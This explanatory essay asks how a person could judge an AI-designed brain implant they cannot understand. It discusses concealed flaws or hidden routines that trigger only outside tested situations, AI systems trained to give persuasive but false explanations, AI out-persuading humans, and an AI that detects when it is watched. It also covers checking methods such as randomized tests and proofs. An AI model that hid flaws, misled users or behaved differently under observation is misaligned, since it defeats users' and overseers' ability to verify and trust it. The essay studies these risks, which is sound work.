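# Judging an AI-designed cognitive upgrade that its user cannot understand

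## What has to be verified, and why it is hard

A cognitive upgrade is a change to a person's brain, or to a device joined to it, meant to improve how the person thinks. The usual candidates are drugs, electrical stimulation and brain implants. People have designed nearly all of them so far, and a patient can usually find someone who knows how a treatment works, or at least what nobody has worked out yet. An AI system could also design an upgrade, perhaps by a process that no human can follow. The person offered it would then have to judge it some other way.

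In an imaginary example, an AI system designs a new setting for a memory device implanted in a person's brain. Most adults can keep about four separate items in mind at once, such as four unrelated words. The AI tells the person that the new setting will let them hold eight, but it cannot explain the method in terms that any human can follow. RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a study of devices that link the brain directly to a computer, found none on the market that had robustly raised anyone above normal human capabilities in real-world conditions, whatever the sellers claim.

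The designer's offer contains four claims:

1. The person will gain the promised ability, in this case a memory for eight items.
2. The gain will cost nothing important elsewhere in the person's mind or health.
3. The person's values and identity will stay intact.
4. The upgrade hides nothing.

Evidence for one of these need not support another. If the person scores eight on test after test, we still don't know whether they now sleep badly or find it harder to let go of a thought, because the tests measured neither. They could do well on a whole battery of mental tests and still care less about their children than they did before. They could also seem like the same person to themselves and their family while the device contains a routine that runs only on some later signal. Bad results on one do count somewhat against the others, because a designer that was wrong about memory is less credible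 on everything else.

The claims also differ in how they can be checked. An afternoon of testing with a list of words can largely settle the first. The second and fourth are claims that something is absent, and nobody can list every place where a cost or a hidden routine might turn up. The third is hard to verify because the upgrade has changed the person who reports afterwards that their values are unchanged, a puzzle that the philosopher Peter Suber explored in an essay on self-modification. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) concludes that such implants raise questions about selfhood that go well beyond practical pros and cons.

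Doctors already face a small version of the problem, limited to the second claim, with devices whose engineers understand them. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the safety evidence and concluded that no single test can establish that an implant is safe over the long term. Clinical examination, brain imaging, device readings and participants' own outcomes each provide different evidence, and someone has to interpret them together over time. The published studies have small, sometimes overlapping groups of participants and incomplete long-term follow-up.

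### What the person does not know

A person can fail to understand a design for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which it is.

Perhaps nobody has explained the design yet, though more research may eventually do so. Machine learning routinely produces unexplained designs, because training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, and no engineer chooses them one by one. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, now trains software on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' recordings to turn noisy brain signals into a steadier form, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. In one experiment, the company moved a model from one participant to another with 99% of its weights frozen, and the model still performed better than the second participant's existing software. The engineers could measure this improvement without knowing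 what each weight represents.

An explanation may exist but be too advanced for this user, as a proof can be for someone who lacks ten years of mathematics. The user can then study, or ask someone who has the training. If no human could ever follow the explanation, the user can only ask other AI systems.

The AI designer, or the company that runs it, may also have an explanation the user could follow but withhold it, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to avoid putting the user off. Neither research nor study helps with that, though a regulator can demand disclosure and the user can decline the upgrade.

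A user cannot easily tell whether an AI system is withholding an explanation or no explanation exists, because the two situations look the same to them. A system that is withholding one can say that none exists, and a user who cannot follow the design is badly placed to contradict it.

A flaw can be an honest error, which the designer did not intend and does not know of. It can also be concealed, meaning that the tests do not show it and the designer either knows of it or has been shaped by selection to produce it. Ordinary testing is much better at finding honest errors. Suppose the new setting causes a lapse of judgment in one task out of every hundred, at random. The chance that 300 independent test tasks all miss it is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Now suppose the lapse occurs only when the person is thinking about switching the setting off, and no tester tries that. The lapse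 then never occurs during testing, and 300,000 tasks would do no better than 300. A designer can produce concealed flaws without planning to. If developers reward it for upgrades that pass a set of tests, they may end up with upgrades whose flaws appear in situations those tests do not cover.

How much a flaw matters depends partly on how deep the change goes. A shallow change alters what reaches the mind or what leaves it. For example, the cochlear implant turns sound into electrical stimulation of the hearing nerve, and has about a million users according to Deutschlandfunk's *Hirnimplantate*. A deep change alters the processes by which a person remembers, wants and judges. Popular Science reports that the American startup Motif Neurotech has permission to try a stimulating implant in about ten people with severe depression and follow them for 12 months. The purpose of that implant is to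 change how they feel. It is safer to class the memory implant as deep too, although it sounds like extra storage, because people use the same small store to hold two options side by side and compare them, including the options of keeping the implant and giving it up.

Reversibility is separate from depth. Switching a setting off may not return the person to their earlier state, because brains adapt to the devices connected to them. Some devices depend on this adaptation. The German company CorTec has implanted a system in three stroke patients that reads brain signals and stimulates in response, in the hope that new nerve connections will form. Any new connections would presumably remain after the stimulation stops. Going back can also cause harm. Tu lists the loss of functions that participants had come to depend on among the recorded safety problems. One of RAND's nine recommendations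 to policymakers is to "promote reversibility", which is easier to do for the hardware than for a person who has lived with it for two years.

The last distinction is between relying on a thing and trusting an agent. People rely on a bridge when they expect it to hold, and a long record of holding is good evidence that it will. They trust a surgeon when they expect the surgeon to be honest with them and to care how things turn out, and a surgeon, unlike a bridge, can betray them. The user of the memory implant would rely on the implant and would have to decide whether to trust the AI that designed it. A record of good performance supports reliance much more strongly than trust, since a dishonest agent also performs well while that serves its purpose. A commenter on the forum essay *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, discussing which people one could safely make far more intelligent, looks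 instead for a history of keeping promises when doing so required real sacrifice and no reward was in sight. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI system that has existed for eight months and can detect when people are watching it.

### Why anyone wants such an upgrade

Some of the interest in making humans smarter comes from people who fear AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the companies racing to build superintelligent AI will get everyone killed, because nobody knows how to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give such a system aims that humanity could accept. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain why they would like smarter humans to work on this problem.

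They think the problem is soluble, but that human researchers are not capable enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. They compare the researchers to alchemists, who were confident and wrong. Giving the problem to an AI does not avoid this difficulty. An AI that can solve what the best human researchers cannot is already smart enough to be dangerous, and people cannot check whether its proposal is safe. Humans, by contrast, mostly start out with decent motives. If some were made a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann, they might catch themselves rationalizing, and might come to expect an idea to work only when it does.

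Yudkowsky and Soares call it very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they think the upgraded researchers would need years or decades, with AI development halted in the meantime. They want the enhancement to be modest and slow, and given to people who are already visibly altruistic.

They also suggest that AI narrowly aimed at biotechnology might speed the work up, but this raises their own objection again. If people cannot check an alignment proposal that an AI system wrote, it is unclear why they could check a change to the brain that an AI system designed. The objection is partly met because some effects can be measured directly. Anyone can check whether a person recalls eight words, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares see no comparable ground truth for alignment. A narrow system is also less likely to conceal anything, so the main worry would be unintentional error. But the word test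 covers only the first claim. The third claim is that the upgraded researcher still has the decent motives that made them a good candidate. Checking that looks a good deal like the alignment problem again, and the plan fails if the claim is false.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful. It argues that people can observe their own minds from the inside and that their values become more stable as they get better at it, so an implant that raised intelligence and left introspection working would tend to keep its user's values stable. The essay acknowledges that it has no good answer yet on what sort of algorithm would do this, but it proposes the constraint that the added computation should pass back through ordinary brain activity every few steps, so that the person can still notice what is going on. If nobody can understand the upgrade, its user has no assurance that it meets this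 constraint.

Technologists tend to give a simpler reason, which is keeping up with AI. In Fortune (2024) and on a podcast, Musk described Neuralink's long-term goal as a closer symbiosis between people and AI, with the implant letting a person communicate faster. Silicon Valley calls the end point "the Merge", Vance explains in *The Merge*, his portrait of the company's first patient. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until implants can augment their intelligence, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Neuralink's head surgeon has suggested that Wang may be planning around capabilities that do not work as he imagines. Venture investment in neurotechnology was $2.3 billion in 2025, up from $293 million a decade earlier, according to the same column.

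### What implants do at the end of 2026

Current devices are far from the memory implant. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that barely a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted brain-computer interface in clinical trials by October. Most of these devices read from the brain. Electrodes pick up the activity that goes with an intended movement, and software turns it into the motion of a cursor or robotic arm for people who can no longer move their limbs.

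Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists studies for people with paralysis and with severe speech impairment, and an upcoming one for vision loss. More than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies. On 25 November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial in people with the nerve disease ALS. Results from a pivotal trial, which comes late in testing, can support an application to sell the device. Silverman (2026) warns in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for the trial is not approval of the implant, which remains investigational. China's regulator has already cleared an implant for sale, NEO, for people paralyzed by a spinal injury in the neck. La Nación's *Antes que Neuralink, China aprueba su primer chip cerebral* calls it the first invasive interface to become a commercial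 medical device. In July, China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported that a patient in Shanghai had become the first to receive a commercially approved implant.

No company appears to offer a brain implant to healthy people who want to think better. Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, hopes to implant an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030, but the FDA's current permissions cover only research in patients with severe neurological conditions, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Stimulation through a headset, which requires no surgery, can slightly improve concentration and memory, according to studies the ethicist Marcello Ienca cites in Mint.

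The memory implant would also have to write to the brain, and writing is crude. Kozai (2026) writes in *Aren't you worried about mind control?* that when researchers stimulate the area that serves the hand, one electrode produces a buzzing, the next a tapping, and another a feeling of cold. In the visual area, people see separate spots that do not add up to a picture. Researchers learn this by asking the participant, which Kozai says is the only way to find out. (An AI system has already designed the stimulation for one blind patient.) Asking works well enough for a spot of light, but it is a poor way to detect a change in someone's values.

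So the medical evidence applies only in part. When a paralyzed man moves a cursor, everyone in the room can see the gain, and he had little of that function left to lose. A healthy user of the memory implant starts with a mind that works, so the gain is harder to see and the user has far more to lose. That user can still judge the offer in seven ways, which help more with some of the four claims than with others.

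| Means of judging | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|
| Explanation | All four, if the account is true and the user can follow it |
| Checks and proofs | The promised ability; the others only where someone can state them precisely |
| Tests of mental ability | The promised ability, and costs in whatever else the tests measure |
| Staged trials | The promised ability and costs; values in part, through people who know the user |
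| Independent evaluators | All four, but less so where evaluators make correlated errors, meaning the same mistakes from a shared cause |
| Reversal | None directly; it limits the loss if a claim proves false |
| Deference (adopting the designer's judgment unchecked) | All four at once, and only as far as the designer merits trust |

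## Why an explanation may be impossible or misleading

The obvious question about the memory implant is how it works. An explanation has to connect the design to things the user already understands, and even an honest designer that tries hard may be unable to do that. The designer may also give a convincing but false explanation.

### Explanation as a search

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search that can run out of time. They represent each party's knowledge as a network of concepts, with a link between any two that fit together. To convey a new concept, the explainer must find one the listener already has and build a path from it to the new one. Suppose an engineer has to explain to a doctor a diagnostic program that pools the votes of many simple decision procedures. The engineer could start with why patients seek second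 opinions, which the doctor already understands, but an engineer who starts with the mathematics may run out of time before thinking of second opinions.

The explainer cannot see the listener's network, so it tries its own concepts one at a time until it hits one that the listener shares. Let N_R be the number of concepts the explainer has, and N_K the number of those that the listener shares. T is the number of attempts up to and including the first success, and its average is

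E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

The formula follows from a simple picture. Leaving out the concept to be explained, the explainer has N_R − 1 concepts to try, in random order. The N_K shared ones divide the unshared ones into N_K + 1 stretches, all of the same average length. The explainer must get through the first stretch and then make one more attempt, which comes to N_R / (N_K + 1). If each attempt takes a minute, the averages look like this:

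| Explainer's concepts (N_R) | Shared concepts (N_K) | Average attempts | Time without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | about 17 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 10,000 | about a week |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 100,000 | about ten weeks |

As AI systems learn more, N_R can keep growing, but N_K is limited because a listener cannot share more concepts than they have. If the explainer has a million concepts, the listener would have to share 9,999 of them to bring the average back to 100 attempts.

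It can also be rational to give up even when there is a shared concept that the parties have not yet found. Every attempt takes both parties' time, and every failure is evidence that they share less than they thought. Truong and colleagues consider a case where the parties have no idea how much they share and treat every amount as equally likely. The first attempt then has a one-in-two chance of success. If it fails, the second has about a one-in-three chance, and after nine failures the chance is one in eleven. At that point, another attempt makes sense only if understanding the design is worth at least eleven times as much as the time the attempt takes. Parties who are confident from the start that they share a lot will persist longer. So if a designer gives up on explaining the memory implant, that does not show it is hiding something.

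Most of the model's assumptions make explanation easier. Both parties are honest and want the explanation to work, they communicate perfectly, and the explainer can put everything it knows into words. The listener knows how large the explainer's network is and accepts any path to the new concept, however long. Every concept in the network is linked to every other, so the explainer can move directly between any two. Real knowledge has far fewer links, and Truong and colleagues conclude that real explanations are harder than the formula suggests.

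The model looks too pessimistic in one respect, though. Its explainer has no idea which concepts are shared, whereas an AI system trained on a vast amount of human writing has a fair idea of what people know. The model also leaves out probably the hardest part of explaining, which is getting from a shared concept to the target. In a complete network every shared concept is one step from the target, so the explainer only has to find a place to start. The designer of the memory implant could start from "nerve cell" straight away and then need forty thousand steps of argument, more than anyone could keep in mind at once. The formula doesn't count those steps, and the table is not an estimate for a real designer. The model does show that an honest, willing and articulate explainer can still fail.

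### Options that human concepts do not fit

The search model assumes that a path exists. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer gives a reason to doubt this for very advanced systems. He argues that a superintelligent AI would have options no human could think of, and that human concepts would fit them badly. He cannot give an example, because a human would then have thought of it, so he imagines humans who serve ants instead.

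In one of his stories, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on vast farms and drop them next to ant colonies to spear them. The ants would think this worse than having no humans around, but they have no concept of a farm and nobody could give them one. In another story, the humans are allowed to act only in ways that ants can recognize. When a fungus strikes, they lead the infected ants away from the colony. They are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, because ants could not recognize it, and many colonies collapse.

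Conitzer sets cognitive enhancement aside, so applying this to the memory implant goes further than he does. Suppose the user asks whether the new setting will change their values. The designer may foresee a change that people have no word for, and "no" may be the closest to a true answer that the user's vocabulary allows. The fungus story is also a reason not to be too cautious. A person who refuses every upgrade they cannot understand will avoid some bad ones, but will also miss any good ones that humans lack the concepts to understand.

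One reply is that AI may not end up so far ahead of us, and that a talented person could perhaps follow any single one of its ideas with some help and a lifetime of study. Conitzer doubts this, because humans appeared so recently that it would be surprising if they were already near the limit of possible intelligence, and because a century of quantum physics has not produced a good intuitive grasp of the subject. The quantum physics example seems to help his opponents about as much as it helps him, because physicists who cannot picture what an electron is doing can still predict its behavior extremely well. A user who could predict the memory implant's behavior that well would be in a strong position. Conitzer's argument also applies less to a narrow system that designs implants and does little else, since such a system need not be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants.

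### A circuit that nobody reasoned out

Some designs have no explanation because no human or machine arrived at them by reasoning. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit produced by trial and selection on a real chip.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady five volts for one and zero for the other. A clock would have made this trivial, but he allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle lasts a millisecond for the lower tone and a tenth of a millisecond for the higher. Many people thought the task impossible.

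A desktop computer began with 50 random settings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and gave a higher score the further apart the average output voltages for the two tones were. The best setting went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by recombining and randomly altering settings, favoring those that had scored well. None of the original 50 could do the task, and the best of them put out five volts whichever tone was played. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

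Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by holding cells at constant values and watching for any deterioration. He found that only 32 mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that neighboring cells were affecting one another through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears on a circuit diagram.

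The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. The chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly in that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. He also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, where the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored full performance.

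Nobody could have learned from the circuit diagram that an open window would matter. A setting for the memory implant, found by trial on one person's brain, could similarly depend on how that person sleeps or what medication they take. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a design would score well only if it worked on all of them. He did not promise success, because no experiment can cover every combination of conditions. The method also helps only with conditions that somebody thinks to vary.

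Engineers can measure the performance of Neuralink's recent software for steadying brain signals much better than they can explain how it works. The software still worked when it was moved, almost unchanged, from one participant to another, a test similar to Thompson's moving his circuit to another part of the chip. This suggests that most of what the software had learned was not specific to one brain, though a single transfer is too little evidence to tell how far that holds.

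### Explanations that persuade without being true

When users or developers reward an AI system for explanations they find satisfying, they encourage satisfying explanations, whether or not those explanations are true. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers by what looks right to them, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is adjusted to score well with the second.

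Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) widens the gap between how often a model's answers seem correct and how often they are. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, they approved more of the answers, though the share of correct ones barely rose. They accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. For wrong answers about the passages, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and still passed the few tests the evaluators wrote.

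The study deserves less weight than it first received. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings, by making the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but how strongly ordinary training produces the effect remains in doubt.

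Newer experiments measure how explanations affect the people who read them, so they do not depend on that result. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced users that an answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. Users also rated whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that a model had written afterwards and independently, and the lowest to the AI's own reasoning traces, which they called helpful in only 56.5% of cases. A user who wants to know why the designer chose a setting may therefore prefer a well-written story to the actual record. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations appeared to make people rely more on the AI's predictions without making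 their decisions more accurate.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people judge an AI's answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support for people answering questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. AI explanations worked best. People who read them agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but overruled only 47.5% of its wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants caught mistakes by comparing the AI's explanation with the evidence available to them.

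These results are compatible if explanations help mainly when the reader can check them against something. An LSAT question states the relevant facts, so a reader can see whether the reasoning follows from them. The user of the memory implant has no such facts about their own nerve cells, and would have to judge an explanation largely by whether it is coherent, even though false explanations can be coherent too.

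An AI system that set out to persuade users would probably be good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, mostly about British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The AI systems still shifted people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

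The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the number of claims it makes. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

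The study measured attitudes to policy, not beliefs about an implant, and somebody facing brain surgery would presumably pay closer attention than a paid survey participant. Even so, it suggests two precautions. The user can insist on short answers at a human pace, with time to look things up. The user can also wait before deciding, because a person who agreed to the implant the same afternoon would still have it after the persuasion had worn off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

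An AI's record of good advice can make the problem worse. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a history of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. For human advisers, being right helped most clearly. An AI designer that has given a user two years of sound advice about tax and travel may therefore persuade them more easily about the implant, where they cannot check what it says.

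### What a partial explanation is worth

An incomplete explanation can still be useful if it makes predictions that others can test. Suppose the designer says that the new setting keeps the eight items apart by giving each its own moment in a repeating cycle of brain activity. If that is right, the user should tend to confuse items that are next to each other in the cycle, and disturbing the rhythm should make them lose several items at once.

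A successful prediction supports an account more strongly when success would be surprising if the account were false. Suppose the user gives the account a 10% chance of being true, and each of three independent predictions has a 90% chance of succeeding if the account is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the account by 4.5, so three successes raise its probability from 10% to about 91%.

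That calculation fails if the designer chooses the predictions. It may already have measured how the device behaves and made up an explanation to fit, in which case the predictions will succeed whether or not the explanation is true. The user does better to have someone else work out what the explanation implies and test things the designer has not mentioned. Even then, success would not show that the explanation is complete. A true description of how the setting stores words could leave out its effect on sleep, or a routine unrelated to memory.

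A partial explanation can also settle a narrow but important question. Engineers who later studied Thompson's circuit simulated it and rebuilt it from separate components, but neither version worked. They never established which physical effect it used to measure time, but they found that the whole circuit returned to the same fixed state in every cycle of the input tone. This made it very unlikely that a fault would slowly build up over months of use, which Thompson's tests could not have shown because they lasted only seconds. An engineer could look for a similar reset in the memory implant without knowing how the setting improves memory, but the brain connected to the implant has no such reset.

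## Checks and proofs that do not require understanding

A person can sometimes confirm that an answer is right without following the reasoning that produced it. Arithmetic offers an unusually clear example.

### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a table of numbers. To find one entry in the product of two matrices, a person takes a row from the first and a column from the second, multiplies them number by number, and adds up the results. This is quick for small matrices and slow for large ones. Suppose an AI system multiplies A by B and reports the answer C:

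```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

The bottom right entry of C is wrong. It should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to catch such errors without repeating the multiplication. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, explain it in their survey of programs whose answers are easy to check. The checker makes up a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by it, and then multiplies A by the result. The checker also multiplies C by the same column. If C is correct, the two results always match. With matrices this small there are only four columns to choose from:

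| Random column | A × (B × column) | C × column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error exposed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error exposed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |

The column (1, 0) misses the error because its zero cancels out the second column of C, where the error is.

At least half of the possible columns expose any false product, however large the matrices are. If one entry of C is off by some amount d, the possible columns can be sorted into pairs that differ only in the position that multiplies this entry. Switching from one column in a pair to the other changes the mismatch in that row by exactly d, so the mismatch must be nonzero for at least one of them, and that column exposes the error. A false product therefore has at most a one-in-two chance of passing one round, and at most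 a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 independent rounds.

The test also saves work. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the school method takes a billion multiplications. One round of Freivalds' test takes at most three million, so 20 rounds take at most 60 million.

The guarantee holds no matter who produced C or why, so it covers planted errors as well as honest mistakes. Ordinary testing cannot guarantee this much. Every possible error in the matrix product shows up in at least half of the tests, so no error can be confined to one special situation, as it can in a memory implant that lapses only when the user thinks about switching it off.

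The check works only if the checker chooses the random columns after the designer has committed to an answer, and if the designer cannot predict them. If the checker predictably used (1, 0), the designer could fill the second column of C with anything and still pass.

### Checkers and witnesses

In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) developed a general theory of this kind of test. Their checker tests a program's answer for one input, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. It very probably accepts the answer if the program is correct on every input, and very probably rejects the answer if it is wrong. If the answer is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject it.

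One of their checkers tests a program that decides whether two networks have the same shape, meaning that relabeling the points of one can produce the other. This can be hard to determine for large networks. Suppose the program claims that two networks have different shapes. The checker secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result has the same shape as the first network. If the shapes really differ, a correct program will say yes whenever the checker picked the first network and no whenever it picked the second. If the shapes are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either network, so the program can only guess. A false claim has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds of this test. The checker doesn't need to analyze the networks, because it only compares the program's answers with its own secret choices.

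A user could borrow this idea. Suppose the designer of the memory implant claims that it can tell from brain recordings whether the new setting has disturbed someone's sleep. The user could give the designer unlabeled recordings from nights with the setting on and nights with it off. If the designer consistently sorts them correctly, it can detect some difference, but the user still would not know whether that difference is harmless.

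McConnell and colleagues favor a different arrangement, in which the program must supply a witness along with its answer. A witness is evidence that makes the answer easy to check. For example, a program might decide whether a host can seat guests at two tables so that no two enemies share a table. If the answer is yes, the witness is a seating plan. If the answer is no, the witness is a ring with an odd number of guests in which each is an enemy of the next. Neighbors in the ring must sit at different tables, but alternating tables around an odd ring puts the last guest at the same table as the first, who is also an enemy. The host can see that such a ring makes a plan impossible without knowing how the program found it or why there is always such a ring when no plan exists.

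The method behind the answer can therefore be far beyond the user's competence, but the user does have to understand why the witness proves the answer. McConnell and colleagues insist on this as firmly as on a simple checker. They knew of more than a hundred programs of this kind, covering most of the problems in an introductory course. For some other problems they knew of no suitable witness, such as one showing that a given way of cutting a network in two is the smallest possible cut.

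Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the survey, came to the idea through an error of their own. Their software library included a program that checked whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and it sometimes answered no when the answer was yes. The programmer had made a mistake in implementing the method, but users had accepted the program's answers partly because mathematicians had proved the method correct. A user of the memory implant could similarly take a sound theory of memory as proof that the device follows it.

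Witnesses also help when a company withholds its design to protect a trade secret. In the lecture *Certifying Algorithms*, which has the same title as the survey, Mehlhorn points out that a company may keep its program secret and publish only the checker.

### Machine-checked proofs

The checks described so far each test one answer. A formal proof uses fixed rules of logic to derive a statement about a program, and that statement can cover everything the program might do. Such proofs are often too long for anyone to read, but a small program can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones.

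In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that a human write an exact description of what a piece of software should do, and that a powerful AI system then write the software and a proof that it fits the description. A proof checker of about 300 lines would confirm the proof. In his group's experiments, AI systems managed to write both the software and the proof for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The success rate on the easier task of proving things about existing software had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

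The lower figures are less worrying than they look, because when the AI fails, the checker rejects the proof and the user is left without a verified program. Safety depends on the checker never accepting a bad proof, and people can inspect its 300 lines closely.

Tegmark also suggests that people should have their most powerful AI systems write down what they have learned as ordinary software, then verify and deploy that software instead of the AI systems. The memory implant would then run a fixed program with proven properties instead of a large neural network. He conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to write down a larger share of what they know. If he is wrong, the best settings for the implant may be ones that nobody can turn into checkable software.

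A proof about software does not cover faults in the machine that runs it. McConnell and colleagues point out that strict verification would have to include the processor, the operating system and the compiler, which translates the program for the machine. One version of Intel's Pentium chip divided some numbers incorrectly because a table inside it was incomplete, so even a flawless program could give wrong answers on it. In a more extreme case, one cell in Thompson's evolved circuit affected the output without being connected to it, so a valid proof based on the circuit diagram would have reached a false conclusion.

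### Whether the four claims can be made exact

All these methods need an exact specification. McConnell and colleagues divide it into a precondition, which the input has to satisfy, and a postcondition, which the input and output have to satisfy together. Freivalds' test has a specification whose meaning nobody disputes. The precondition is that A and B are matrices of the right size, and the postcondition is that C equals A times B.

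Most of what people want from a cognitive upgrade is much vaguer. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened their critique of attempts to make programming more like mathematics with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser: when somebody offers a precise definition to replace a vague idea, how do they intend to show that the two are the same? They cannot prove it formally, because the vague idea is not formal. A person has to judge whether the definition matches what they meant.

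Each of the designer's four claims has some version that is exact enough to check:

| Claim | A version exact enough to check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The promised ability | The user repeats eight random words in order in at least 90 of 100 trials | Whether the extra memory is any use outside the test |
| No important cost elsewhere | The device never delivers more than a stated electrical charge, and the user sleeps as long as before | Any cost that nobody put on the list |
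| Values and identity intact | The user gives the same answers to 500 questions about what matters to them | Changes that the questions do not touch |
| Nothing hidden | The device accepts no command without the user's key | What the stimulation itself does to the brain |

The version of the first claim loses the least. With it, the user can also copy the best feature of Freivalds' test by having someone draw the words at random after the designer has committed to a setting.

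The second claim breaks up into smaller ones. Engineers can prove some of these, such as a limit on electrical charge, because they concern only the device. Proving a claim about the user, such as one about sleep, would require a precondition that describes the user's brain, and nobody can write one. For the foreseeable future, engineers can use formal proof only for the device and will have to test its effects on the user by experiment.

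Rosser's question becomes very hard to answer for the third claim. A person might give the same 500 answers and care less about all of them. Ordinary life also changes people's answers, so a strict test would count changes such as falling in love as damage. Loosening the test to allow for healthy change would require an exact definition of it.

Proofs about software can establish part of the fourth claim, but the rest is harder to prove. They can rule out a routine that waits for a secret radio signal. They can also show that the device's output depends only on the chosen setting and the last few seconds of brain activity, which would rule out a routine that waits for a particular date. They cannot easily rule out a setting that behaves differently when the user is thinking of giving it up, because stating that requirement exactly would mean defining the thought in terms of electrode readings.

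### Whether checking is easier than designing

Few things that matter to people have a specification as good as a matrix product's, and researchers disagree about how well people can check work without such a specification. Optimists start from everyday cases. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei mentions sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but almost none to check, and the Instagram website, which took a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

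Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, thinks checking is much easier than designing in virtually every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Testing a graphics chip is far easier than building one. He expects the same of philosophy and AI alignment research, though he admits the evidence there is less objective. He was replying to Yudkowsky's view that humans could not verify what a powerful AI system proposed.

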